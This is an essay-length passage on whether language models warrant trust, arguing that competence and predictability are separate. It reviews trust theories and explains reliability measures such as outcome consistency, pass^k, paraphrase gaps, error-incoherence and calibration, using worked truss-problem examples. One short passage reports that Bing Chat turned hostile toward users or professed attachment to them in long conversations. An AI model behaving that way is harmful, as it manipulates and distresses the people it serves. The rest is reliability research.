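# Competence and Predictability as Separate Grounds for Trusting Language Models

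## What theories of trust say about competence and predictability

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. People now give assistants built on these models work they would once have given a colleague, such as checking a contract or writing software. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the assistant can do and how consistently it does it. Suppose an engineer gives an assistant a hard problem about the forces in a bridge truss, and the assistant solves it, with every step correct. The next morning she enters the problem again with two sentences swapped and the supports renamed, which doesn't change the bridge, and the assistant gets it wrong. She now has some evidence that the assistant can solve such problems but that she cannot count on it to do so.

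The correct answer is evidence of competence, the ability to do a kind of task well, which researchers usually estimate from accuracy over many tasks. The wrong answer counts against predictability, which covers both stability and foreseeability. A system is stable if it behaves the same way when the task stays the same and only the run, the wording or irrelevant context changes. It is foreseeable if someone can tell in advance, or from a warning sign, which tasks it will fail. Stability does not guarantee foreseeability, because a system may fail on the same odd tasks every time without anyone being able to identify those tasks before trying them. An unstable system can still be partly foreseeable, since it might become erratic only on problems above a certain length, and a user could learn that.

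An assistant's answers can vary because of how the model produces them. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random, choosing the more probable ones more often. This process is called sampling, and a bad choice early in a calculation can spoil everything after it. Operators can reduce the randomness so that the software always picks the most probable option, but answers can still vary for other reasons. The probabilities depend on the exact input text, so rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. The input also includes earlier messages, attached documents, and instructions from the company that runs the assistant, which the user may never see.

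### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by the engineers Lee and See of research on how people work with automated systems, distinguishes "trust" from "reliance", two words that can be interchangeable in everyday speech. It uses a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour that also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because he doesn't have time to engage it. Another operator, with too much else to do, may switch on a controller that he does not much trust.

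Researchers on organisations draw the line in a slightly different place. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, and regardless of any power to monitor or control them. Lee and See regard this as the most widely accepted definition, though in their own scheme a willingness is an intention and not an attitude. The disagreement does little damage. On either view trust comes before the act and depends on beliefs about the other party. So one can take trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's conduct because of what one believes about it, and reliance as acting on the assumption that the other will perform, whatever one's attitude. (Many philosophers are stricter and reserve trust for agents that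 have motives or commitments.)

Reliance on a system is warranted when the available evidence about that system justifies it, and data on users' habits cannot establish this. Lee and See give two examples that show what people did, but not whether the evidence justified it. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and may have lost the benefits.

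Lee and See hold that trust is appropriate when it matches the system's true capabilities. This is close to warranted trust but not the same, since a person can achieve the match by luck, or miss it despite excellent evidence on the day the system first breaks. For Lee and See, a good match has resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It also has specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular functions of the system and follows changes in capability from moment to moment. This demands a lot of the engineer. Her trust can follow her assistant's fluctuations only if she can tell when one is coming, so Lee and See's ideal, though stated in terms of capability, also requires foreseeability.

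### Where the theories place the two qualities

Much of the theory of trust that researchers now apply to machines began as theory about people. Most of the theorists distinguish competence from predictability in their definitions.

One starting point for research on trust in machines is the sociologist Bernard Barber's 1983 account of trust as a set of expectations. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, list these as persistence, technical competence and fiduciary responsibility. Persistence is the background expectation that the natural and social order will continue much as before. Technical competence is the expectation that someone will perform a role capably, and fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people who owe a duty to others will put those others' interests above their own. Competence is therefore a separate category in Barber's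 account, while the closest match to predictability is persistence, which is much more general.

Competence and predictability are not entirely separate, though. Barber also divided technical competence into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance, and the last of these seems to require steadiness. By that standard the engineer's assistant is partly competent, because its first answer was evidence of something like expert knowledge but it lacked routine performance.

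Bonnie Muir, who studied operators of automated plants, combined Barber's expectations with an account of how trust grows. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes the grid that Muir published in 1994. Barber's expectations form the rows, and the columns are predictability, dependability and faith, stages that Muir took from a study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. The cells give examples of what a person expects at different levels of experience. Muir put competence and predictability on different axes because competence is one thing a person may expect of a machine, while predictability is the basis for that expectation when the machine is still new to her.

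Treating the grounds of trust as a sequence distinguishes them more sharply than a list would, but it also makes competence hard to judge without predictability. Lewis and colleagues describe how trust in a machine first rests on its predictable behaviour. With use, the operator comes to see the machine as dependable, and after long use she generalises about its future behaviour, which this literature calls faith. Researchers dispute this order, and some have found that faith predicts trust in machines better early than late. On the sequence Muir inherited, an operator would have no initial basis for trusting a highly skilled machine whose behaviour never settled into a pattern. Operators may not behave this way, since Muir and Neville Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators' trust rested mainly on the competence they perceived.

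Mayer and colleagues discuss predictability more directly than anyone else in this group, mostly to warn against equating it with trust, which they think definitions by Gabarro, Gambetta, Rotter and others come close to doing. They grant that prediction and trust both reduce uncertainty, but argue that a person can be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always "shoots the messenger", his staff can predict how he will react to bad news, so none of them will risk bringing him any. If predictability were the same as trust, people would also trust someone who consistently ignored their needs. They add that a party may behave predictably well only because someone else enforces it, and that without the enforcement nobody might be willing to be vulnerable to that party. They suggest that this kind of predictability explains cooperation better than it explains trust.

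The argument seems sound, but it shows only that predictability is not sufficient for trust, and leaves open whether it is necessary. The case of the boss even suggests that predictability helps people decide when to rely on someone. His staff do not trust him, but they know exactly which errands to keep away from him. If he shot one messenger in five, with no pattern anyone could discover, they would have much less information to guide them.

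Mayer and colleagues ground trust in ability, benevolence and integrity instead of predictability. Ability is a set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain, so colleagues may trust a gifted analyst with the analysis but not with the call to an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting person, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistent past actions count toward integrity, as does a match between words and deeds, but Mayer and colleagues caution that consistency is not enough, because a person may be consistently self-serving.

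They also hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, so a party can be able but inconsistent. But they describe an inconsistent party as someone who breaks promises or bends principles. In their example, a mentor who knows the profession and has political sense could help a protégé, but whether she will depends on her integrity and goodwill, which are matters of character. The engineer's assistant also had a gap between what it could do and what it would do, but that gap appeared overnight without any change in principles or goodwill. Mayer and colleagues have no term for a skill that comes and goes.

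D. Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany, who wrote on trust in organisations and online commerce, treat predictability as a separate trusting belief, alongside competence, benevolence and integrity. Under this scheme, a user can believe without contradiction that an assistant is highly competent and quite unpredictable, and a questionnaire can record both beliefs. However, a list of beliefs cannot determine how she should combine the two when deciding whether to rely on the assistant.

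Of the theories here, Lee and See's most clearly merges competence and predictability. They sort the grounds of trust in automation into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Under performance they group reliability, predictability and ability, and in describing the early stage of trust between people they write that predictability "is similar to ability". They also combine the two when they summarize the point, writing that operators will tend to trust automation that "reliably achieves" their goals.

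The merging is less thorough than it looks, however. Lee and See include a table that assigns earlier authors' terms to performance, process or purpose, and its entries do not match their prose. The table puts predictability, as Jennings used the word in 1967, under process, along with the consistency in Butler and Cantrell's list. The early stage that the prose calls predictability appears in the table as reliability, under performance. Other theorists also sort the terms differently. Mishra, who interviewed managers about trust, named reliability as one of its dimensions. Lee and See class Mishra's reliability as performance, but Mayer and colleagues say that a lack of it would damage the perception of integrity, which Lee and See themselves liken to process. The same term is therefore grouped with skill in one scheme and with character in the other. This is probably because steadiness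 can reasonably be treated either as part of how well a system performs or as a sign of what kind of system it is.

Lewis and colleagues distinguish reliability from predictability, which the others mostly do not. They use "reliability" for an error rate, typically a constant one, and discuss predictability separately. They cite research in which faults did not necessarily lower trust when people knew about them beforehand. They offer the plausible explanation that someone who knows a machine may fail faces less uncertainty, and so less risk, in using it. They conclude that predictability "may be as (or more) important as reliability". The passage uses "predictability" both for a known success rate, measured over many cases (knowing that a machine fails at all, or how often), and for foreseeability (knowing on which occasions it will fail). An operator can know the success rate precisely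 and still be unable to foresee any of the failures.

### Why one track record seemed to be enough

Most of these theorists could distinguish competence from predictability but seldom needed to, because the track record of a person or an ordinary machine is usually evidence of both. Lee and See define performance as the current and historical operation of the automation, or its track record. Reliability, predictability and ability belong together in their scheme because an observer judges all three from that record.

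For ordinary machines, treating competence and predictability as the same thing is harmless. If a dairy pump delivered the set flow on some mornings but not others, people would call it broken rather than competent. Lewis and colleagues describe conventional automation as pre-programmed and limited to the specific actions its designers built it for. Within those limits, performing well means performing steadily, so a log of past output is evidence of both. Lewis and colleagues expect trust to be more complicated when a machine has to respond to situations its designers did not anticipate.

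Human skill is less consistent than a pump's performance, but it rests on understanding that carries over from one case to the next. Someone who can solve the truss problem can normally still solve it when the supports are renamed, because she understands the truss itself and doesn't rely on the problem's wording. When a skilled person fails at something well within her ability, other people can usually find or guess a reason, such as tiredness, haste or indifference. It was therefore natural for Mayer and colleagues to use character to explain what ability did not.

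Lee and See nearly state the assumption when they describe how people reason about trust. Someone who watches a system perform may infer how it works, and someone who understands how it works can estimate how it will perform. A user can therefore infer from a good record that the mechanism is sound, and then expect the system to keep performing well. Lee and See also note that trust can be robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. If the inference from record to mechanism fails for some class of systems, a user who takes a good record as proof of both skill and steadiness has only one ground for trust, though she believes she has two.

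A little arithmetic shows how much a score can leave out. Imagine three systems that solve, on average, 80 problems out of 100:

- System A solves the same 80 every time and fails the same 20, and all 20 are trusses with more than six supports.
- System B also solves the same 80 every time, but nobody can find anything that its 20 failures have in common.
- System C has an 80 per cent chance of success on every problem, each time it runs.

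Measured by accuracy, the three are equally competent. A is both stable and foreseeable, so the engineer can give it the small trusses and do the large ones herself. B is only stable. Once she has checked one of its answers, she can expect the same result on the same problem, but she can't tell in advance whether it will get a new problem right. C is neither stable nor foreseeable. If she runs it twice on one problem, there is a 32 per cent chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one run succeeds and the other fails. Someone who has thousands of such problems and needs only four in five answers to be right could reasonably use any of the three, provided that the new problems resemble the old. For someone with one bridge to build, the difference between A and the other two may matter more than another ten points of accuracy.

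The pump and the skilled colleague are both somewhat like A, which is why a theory of trust could use one record to judge both competence and predictability. Whether language models are also like A, or closer to B or C, is an empirical question, as is whether the answer changes as the models improve. If one record can't establish both for language models, a capable model may still be worth using, but a good score no longer shows which of its answers to act on. That leaves open what a person may rely on.

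## How competence and predictability are measured apart in language models

Researchers test whether a model is stable by giving it the same task several times and comparing the results. To test foreseeability, they look for something that separates the tasks the model will fail from those it will solve, such as a feature of the task or the model's stated confidence. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, report only how many tasks a model got right in one attempt at each, so they measure neither stability nor foreseeability.

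Suppose the engineer has 100 truss problems and two models to try on them. Model A always solves the same 60 and always fails the other 40. Model B has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem, every time it runs. Both have an accuracy of 60 per cent, and one pass through the problems would hardly distinguish them, because B would also score about 60, give or take five. (Model B is the erratic system C of the earlier example with a lower success rate. Model A could be either of the two stable systems, since its description leaves open whether anyone can pick out its 40 failures beforehand.)

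Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested agents, which are language models that can use tools to act, for instance by searching the web or changing a booking. They write that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks is "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every task.

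### What can vary while the task stays the same

The simplest source of variation is the random sampling of words. A user notices it only if she asks again, and even then she learns little. If the engineer runs one problem through model B twice, there is a 48 per cent chance that one run succeeds and the other fails. She then knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. There is also a 16 per cent chance that both runs fail, and if they fail in the same way, their agreement will make the wrong answer look correct.

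Even if operators switch this randomness off by setting a control called the temperature to zero, answers can still vary, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded total. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left, because it would round down after each step, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. A language model adds many numbers, and the order can depend on how the hardware schedules the work and how many other requests the server is handling. When two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model produces.

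Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and ran every task five times, so that the remaining variation would come from causes like these. They could not do this for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so those results may also include variation from ordinary sampling. On tasks that use the live web, the pages may also change between runs, which adds variation that does not come from the model. A user who gets two different answers cannot tell which of these causes was responsible. If she set the temperature to zero, she may well assume that she has eliminated the variation.

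The effect of wording is harder to notice because people usually phrase a question only one way. A customer who writes "cancel my subscription" never sees what would have happened if she had written "end my plan". The engineer found out about her assistant only because she happened to enter the same problem twice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add in *Same Question, Different Answers* that this raises a question of fairness, since people's phrasing varies with their fluency, background and dialect. Some of them could get worse answers without knowing it.

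Context covers the rest of the input, including any worked examples and the data that tools return. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues changed only the format of the data, for example by renaming a field or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. A user can see her own messages and files, though she may not guess which irrelevant detail changed the output. She usually can't see the operator's instructions or the format of a database, so if either changes, the assistant will seem to have changed for no reason.

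Long conversations can also change a model's behaviour. Soon after Microsoft launched a preview of its Bing Chat assistant in 2023, users found that it could turn hostile or profess attachment to them over a long exchange, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Users noticed this behaviour without measuring it, but an error such as a wrong force calculated for the seventh member of a truss is much easier to miss.

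### Success over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency to measure how stable a model's results are over repeated runs. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². This score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. It equals one minus twice the chance that two runs of the task have different outcomes. Outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

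Two other measures ask about a series of attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. With five attempts, the two models compare as follows:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 |
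| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 |

B's outcome consistency is the lowest that a model with 60 per cent accuracy can have. As k grows, B's pass@k approaches 1 and its pass^k approaches 0, while A scores 0.60 on both for every k. B therefore looks far better than A on pass@5 alone and far worse on pass^5 alone. If the engineer can easily recognise a correct solution, she needs only one good attempt, so pass@k is the relevant score. If the model's output goes into a design unchecked, she needs every attempt to succeed, so pass^k is the relevant score.

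Researchers can only estimate p from the share of successes in the runs they made, and with few runs luck can make an erratic model look steady. In five runs, B would succeed every time or fail every time on about 9 per cent of problems, which would score 1. Another 34 per cent would split four to one and score 0.36. B's average score would be about 0.23, nearly six times the true value of 0.04. With 30 runs it would be about 0.07. A's score would be right with any number of runs, because A never varies, so the error makes the two models look more alike than they are. The published formula has this bias, and Rabanser and colleagues used five runs. Multiplying the estimated variance by 5/4 would correct the average, though individual tasks could then score below zero.

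Outcome consistency does not measure whether a model's results are good. A model that failed all 100 problems every time would also score 1. The measure treats all failures as the same, so a model that gave five different wrong answers to a problem would count as perfectly consistent on it, although a user who saw those answers would call it erratic.

An agent can also reach the same result through different actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. They compare the order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Model A could solve its 60 problems by a new method each time, which would concern an auditor more than it would the engineer. For a brainstorming tool, variety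 might be an advantage.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' sequences of actions as well as their outputs. It distinguishes an agent's core capability from its robustness in carrying out a task, which is close to the distinction between competence and stability. It reports that a minor change to a task can make an agent's whole strategy break down even though the agent has the knowledge it needs. A score for the final result alone may show that such an agent failed, but it gives little help in finding where the agent's behaviour changed.

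### Success over different wordings

To measure how much a model's answers depend on a question's wording, which repeated runs of one wording can't show, Faghih and colleagues removed the random sampling and varied only the phrasing. For each question they had a language model write several paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to discard those that changed its meaning. They then computed the share of questions a model answers correctly on at least one wording and the share it answers correctly on every wording. They call the difference the reliability gap.

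Suppose model B now always gives the same answer to a particular wording, but each wording independently has a 60 per cent chance of producing a correct answer. With five wordings per problem, B would answer at least one correctly for 99 per cent of problems and all five correctly for 8 per cent, a gap of 91 percentage points. If A's answers don't depend on the wording, both of its figures are 60 per cent and its gap is zero. B would look perfectly stable to anyone who ran a single wording five times. A model can therefore be stable over runs but unstable over wordings, so the two kinds of stability need separate tests.

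The gap, like pass^k, depends on the number of tries. With nine wordings of each problem instead of five, B would answer every wording correctly for only 1 per cent of problems, even though the model was the same. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of wordings.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of wording differently. They divide a model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original questions and cap the result at 1. B solves 60 per cent of the problems on average, whichever wording it gets, so it would score close to 1 and look almost perfectly robust. The ratio falls when paraphrasing makes a model worse overall, but gains and losses can cancel out. If rewording turned ten of the engineer's 60 right answers wrong and ten of the 40 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay at 60 per cent even though 20 results had changed. Faghih and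 colleagues detect such changes by comparing results question by question. They count how often the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings, and how often right answers turn wrong and wrong answers turn right.

They interpret success on at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge, which the model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a correct free-form answer by chance, since even a question about a capital city has thousands of possible answers. This is convincing for a question that asks for the forces in a truss. It is much weaker, both for this measure and for pass@5, when few answers are plausible. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, with five tosses per question, would be right at least once on about 97 per cent of them.

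The share of questions answered correctly in every wording has the opposite weakness, since one faulty paraphrase can make a stable model look unstable. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filters on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the set of questions. For one set of school mathematics problems, with about eight paraphrases per problem, agreement was 92.4 per cent. If every disagreement marked a faulty paraphrase and the faults fell at random, nearly half of those problems would have at least one, though many such faults would leave the correct answer unchanged. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter filters, agreement rose to about 97.7 per cent and a substantial gap remained. Faulty paraphrases may enlarge the gap, but they probably don't explain most of it.

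### How much of the error comes from variation

Another approach starts from a model's mistakes and separates the steady ones from the erratic ones. It borrows two terms from statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one (it has nothing to do with prejudice), and variance is how widely single results scatter around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the standard equation:

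error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this equation to many separately trained versions of a model. Hägele and colleagues apply it to one trained model and vary the random sampling. On two multiple-choice tests, they also vary the worked examples that come before the question. They generally collect at least 30 answers to each question. Then they add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error to get error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variation. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all the error comes from variation.

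On the engineer's problems, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and distances are squared. Model B's average result is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1, so its squared bias is 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two add up to its error rate of 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Model A has the same error rate, but all of it comes from 40 problems that it fails every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. Hägele and colleagues score the programming tests in their study in much the same way, recording which of a task's automatic checks the model's code passes and measuring the squared distance from passing all of them.

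Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it is variance as a share of total error. Take a third model that solves every problem with probability 0.9. Its variance is 0.09, much less than B's, and the engineer would find it much steadier. But its error is only 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, well above B's 0.6. Hägele and colleagues note that a model can have a lower error rate and still have a higher error-incoherence. A rise in the share may mean only that steady mistakes have disappeared faster than erratic ones. Checking whether a model has become more erratic in absolute terms also requires looking at the variance itself.

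On multiple-choice questions, the approach can detect variation among wrong answers, which outcome consistency misses. Suppose a model always gets a four-option question wrong but chooses evenly among the three wrong options. Its outcome consistency on that question is 1, because it always fails. If the calculation uses the options themselves and squared distances, a third of the model's error comes from variance. The main version in the study instead compares the probabilities of the options using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but follows the same idea. Any such calculation needs a known right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied, which they did by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

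### Warning signs

Even an erratic model might be safe to use if something warned of its failures. The warning sign researchers most often measure is the model's own confidence. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it had succeeded. They chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can ask for a rating but can't inspect the models' internal probabilities.

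Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, evaluators group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. They subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score is better. If model A rated every answer at 60 per cent, it would score a perfect 1, since 60 per cent of its answers are right. But the engineer would learn only the success rate she already knew, and still couldn't tell which 40 answers to discard.

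Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually scored as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that rated every answer at 60 per cent would score 0.5, no better than guessing. If A rated its 60 right answers at 90 per cent and its 40 wrong ones at 80, its discrimination would be a perfect 1, and the engineer could accept every answer rated above 85. But its calibration would fall to 0.62, mainly because the answers rated at 80 per cent would never be right.

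Researchers often combine the two qualities in the Brier score, which depends on the average squared difference between confidence and result. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, higher is better, and A would score 0.76 with the uninformative rating of 60 per cent and 0.74 with the ratings that separate its answers perfectly. The ratings that are less useful to the engineer would therefore get the higher score. This doesn't make the Brier score a bad measure, because anyone who took the 80 per cent literally would be badly misled. But a user can't tell from a single number whether confidence is too high or too low overall, which they can learn to allow for, or whether it fails to separate good answers from bad.

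Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, which they measure overall with the Brier score. They put stability over repeated runs under "consistency", and stability under changes of wording or data format under "robustness". An agent could therefore score well on their "predictability" while giving different answers every day, as long as its confidence rose and fell with its success.

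Model B could be such an agent. Before a run, each problem has the same 60 per cent chance of being solved, so no forecast could do better than the known success rate. After a run, B's confidence will separate good solutions from bad ones if the forces in a bad solution fail to balance and B gives such solutions low ratings. B would then be unstable but partly foreseeable, while a version of A that rated every solution at 60 per cent would be stable but give no warning of failure.

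Such a warning comes after the task, so it can help the engineer decide whether to use a solution but not which problems to give the model. If an agent issues refunds, a low rating may arrive after the money has been sent.

To choose which problems to hand over, the engineer would have to predict from each problem whether the model will fail it. The stability measures don't show whether she could. Model A has an outcome consistency of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0 whether its 40 failures are all large trusses or have nothing in common that anyone can find. To test whether A's failures are foreseeable, people or another program would have to predict which new problems it will fail, and someone would have to compare those predictions with the results.

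## The view that real competence brings predictability with it

The last section treated a model as competent if it does well on average, even if it succeeds inconsistently. Two arguments challenge this. Philosophers who think of competence as a reliable disposition can object that an erratic system is not yet competent, whatever its score. There is also a mathematical argument that a system with a high enough score can't be very erratic. If either is right, a system that is very good at a task will also be stable at it.

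### Competence as a disposition to succeed

The philosophical argument draws on virtue epistemology, a theory that explains what people know by their intellectual abilities. Ernest Sosa, one of its founders, treats a competence as a disposition, or standing tendency, to succeed when one tries under suitable conditions. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), he says that a competence's completeness depends on skill, shape and situation. An archer's skill is her trained aim. She is in good shape if she is rested and alert, and in a good situation if the light and the distance are right. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, describes skill as the innermost part of a competence. An archer who misses in the dark still has her skill, but if she keeps missing when she is rested and the light is good, she probably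 never had it.

*No Work for Epistemic Dispositions* quotes John Greco's definition of intellectual virtues as dispositions to achieve some result reliably. The reliability requirement is meant to exclude luck. Someone who guesses the right answer has a true belief but doesn't know the answer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) presents this contrast between success from virtue and lucky success as an important theme of virtue epistemology. In *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009), Greco argues that knowledge is one instance of success through ability.

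The argument is quite strong when applied to the engineer's assistant. Anyone who can solve truss problems can still solve them after two sentences are swapped and the supports are given other sensible names. The conditions on the second morning were therefore as suitable as on the first, unlike those of an archer after the lights go out. The assistant still failed. On this view, it had only some chance of solving the problem and its first answer was partly luck, so it lacked competence and was not an example of competence without predictability.

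However, "reliably" is a matter of degree. A baseball batter who gets a hit in three of every ten attempts is very good, and nobody thinks his hits are luck. Model B solves each truss problem with a probability of 60 per cent, so it also has a standing disposition to succeed. If most engineers could solve only one such problem in ten, it would be odd to call B incompetent. A defender of the argument can reply that bridges need a higher standard than baseball. That seems right, but then the stability comes from the high standard, and the mathematical argument shows more exactly how much stability a given standard brings.

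The argument also depends on how the suitable conditions are chosen. If the suitable wordings are those on which the assistant succeeds, every system is perfectly reliable in suitable conditions and the claim is empty. Someone has to fix the conditions before seeing the results, and a person deciding whether to rely on the system has to be able to recognise them. An archer can see that it is getting dark, but the engineer could not tell that one order of sentences was worse than another.

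Philosophers also disagree about whether abilities are dispositions. Virtue epistemologists often start from practical skills, such as archery, and apply their conclusions to knowledge. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* argues that their conception of ability is inadequate even for those skills.

If the dispositional account is correct, competence requires reliable success, so a score from one attempt per problem is incomplete evidence of competence, and the engineer still has to run the repeated tests. The account doesn't make any assistant steadier, so she has the same reasons to check the next answer whether she describes the result as "competent but erratic" or "not yet competent".

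### An ability that does not always show

Since Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, the knowledge or capacity a creature has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. This distinction gives them a reason to be careful about inferring that a system lacks an ability because it failed in apparently good conditions. Chomsky's competence underlies a system's scores, while accuracy is an average of its performances, so "underlying capacity" is a less confusing name for his concept here.

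Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives examples of people knowing more than their behavior shows. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", although they know the verb, and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because their memory runs out. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed infants an object that floated without support, the infants stared at it for longer, as if surprised. Firestone thinks they knew something about gravity and that poor control of their hands had hidden it. He argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines, including image-recognition systems that make bizarre errors, before deciding that a machine lacks what people have.

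Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend this to language models. They define the underlying capacity as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Several things can hide this capacity, including a test that requires something extra. In one experiment they discuss, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. This comparison often gave better results, which suggests that some models were sensitive to the grammar but poor at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. A model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions couldn't answer a test about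 false beliefs in the required format, but the probabilities it gave to the possible completions suggested that it had the relevant ability.

A model may also lack enough computation to finish a task. Many models fail when they must answer at once but succeed when they can first write out intermediate steps. One process inside a model may also interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite research on networks that learned to add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face. The networks had developed a general method, but the answers they had memorised continued to interfere with it on new sums until further training removed those memorised answers.

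If something like this happened to the engineer's assistant, it was capable of solving the truss problem both times, but the new wording interfered. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the question of whether it is fair to discount such slips when judging people but not when judging models. It probably isn't if the purpose is to find out what a model is capable of. But the engineer wants to know whether she can use the next answer, and the model's capacity doesn't help her if it fails to show in that answer.

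Firestone's examples suggest that removing a suspected obstacle and testing again can help distinguish a hidden capacity from a missing one. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but never the syntax. Because he still failed with the obstacle removed, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity. The infants' apparent ignorance, by contrast, disappeared once the test no longer required skilled hands.

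The engineer could do the same. If she suspects that the assistant loses track of renamed supports, she can tell it to list the supports and their positions before calculating. If it then solves nearly all the renamed problems, it had the capacity, and she has found a way to bring it out consistently. If it remains erratic with this and several other reasonable aids, it more likely lacks a general method. She can't prove that, because there may always be an obstacle she hasn't thought of, but that explanation becomes less plausible each time an aid fails.

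The aid also must not do the task for the model, and people can disagree about what the task is. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program. Whether a counting program is a fair aid depends on whether counting is part of the analogy or an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf favour treating it as an extra demand.

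Successes need testing too, since a model may have memorised the answer. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a useful criterion for knowledge of language, which is that performance shows competence if the relevant properties of the input cause it and other properties make no difference. For a truss, moving a load should change the calculated forces in the right way, but renaming a support should not affect them. This criterion makes stability under irrelevant changes part of competence, so it is closer to Sosa's view than to Chomsky's.

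Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to settle whether something is masking a capacity is to look inside the model for the mechanism. A general method for addition would count in the model's favour, even if people add differently, but a giant table of memorised sums would not. They warn that researchers can find a mechanism in a large network that contributes little to what the network does. The engineer can't inspect her assistant this way, so she has to rely on varying the problems and the aids.

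### How accuracy limits instability

The mathematical argument uses accuracy, so it doesn't depend on a definition of competence. It also uses outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task.

Let a be the average of p over all tasks, which is the model's accuracy. The average of 2p − 1 is then 2a − 1. The average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of their average, and the difference between the two is the variance of the numbers. Doubling p multiplies its variance by four, so:

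outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × (variance of p across tasks)

A variance can't be negative, so outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². As a check, take two tasks that a model solves with probabilities of 1 and 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.9, and its consistency scores are 1 and 0.36, which average 0.68. The formula gives 0.64 + 4 × 0.01, which is also 0.68.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible chance that two runs of a task differ |
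|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 2% |

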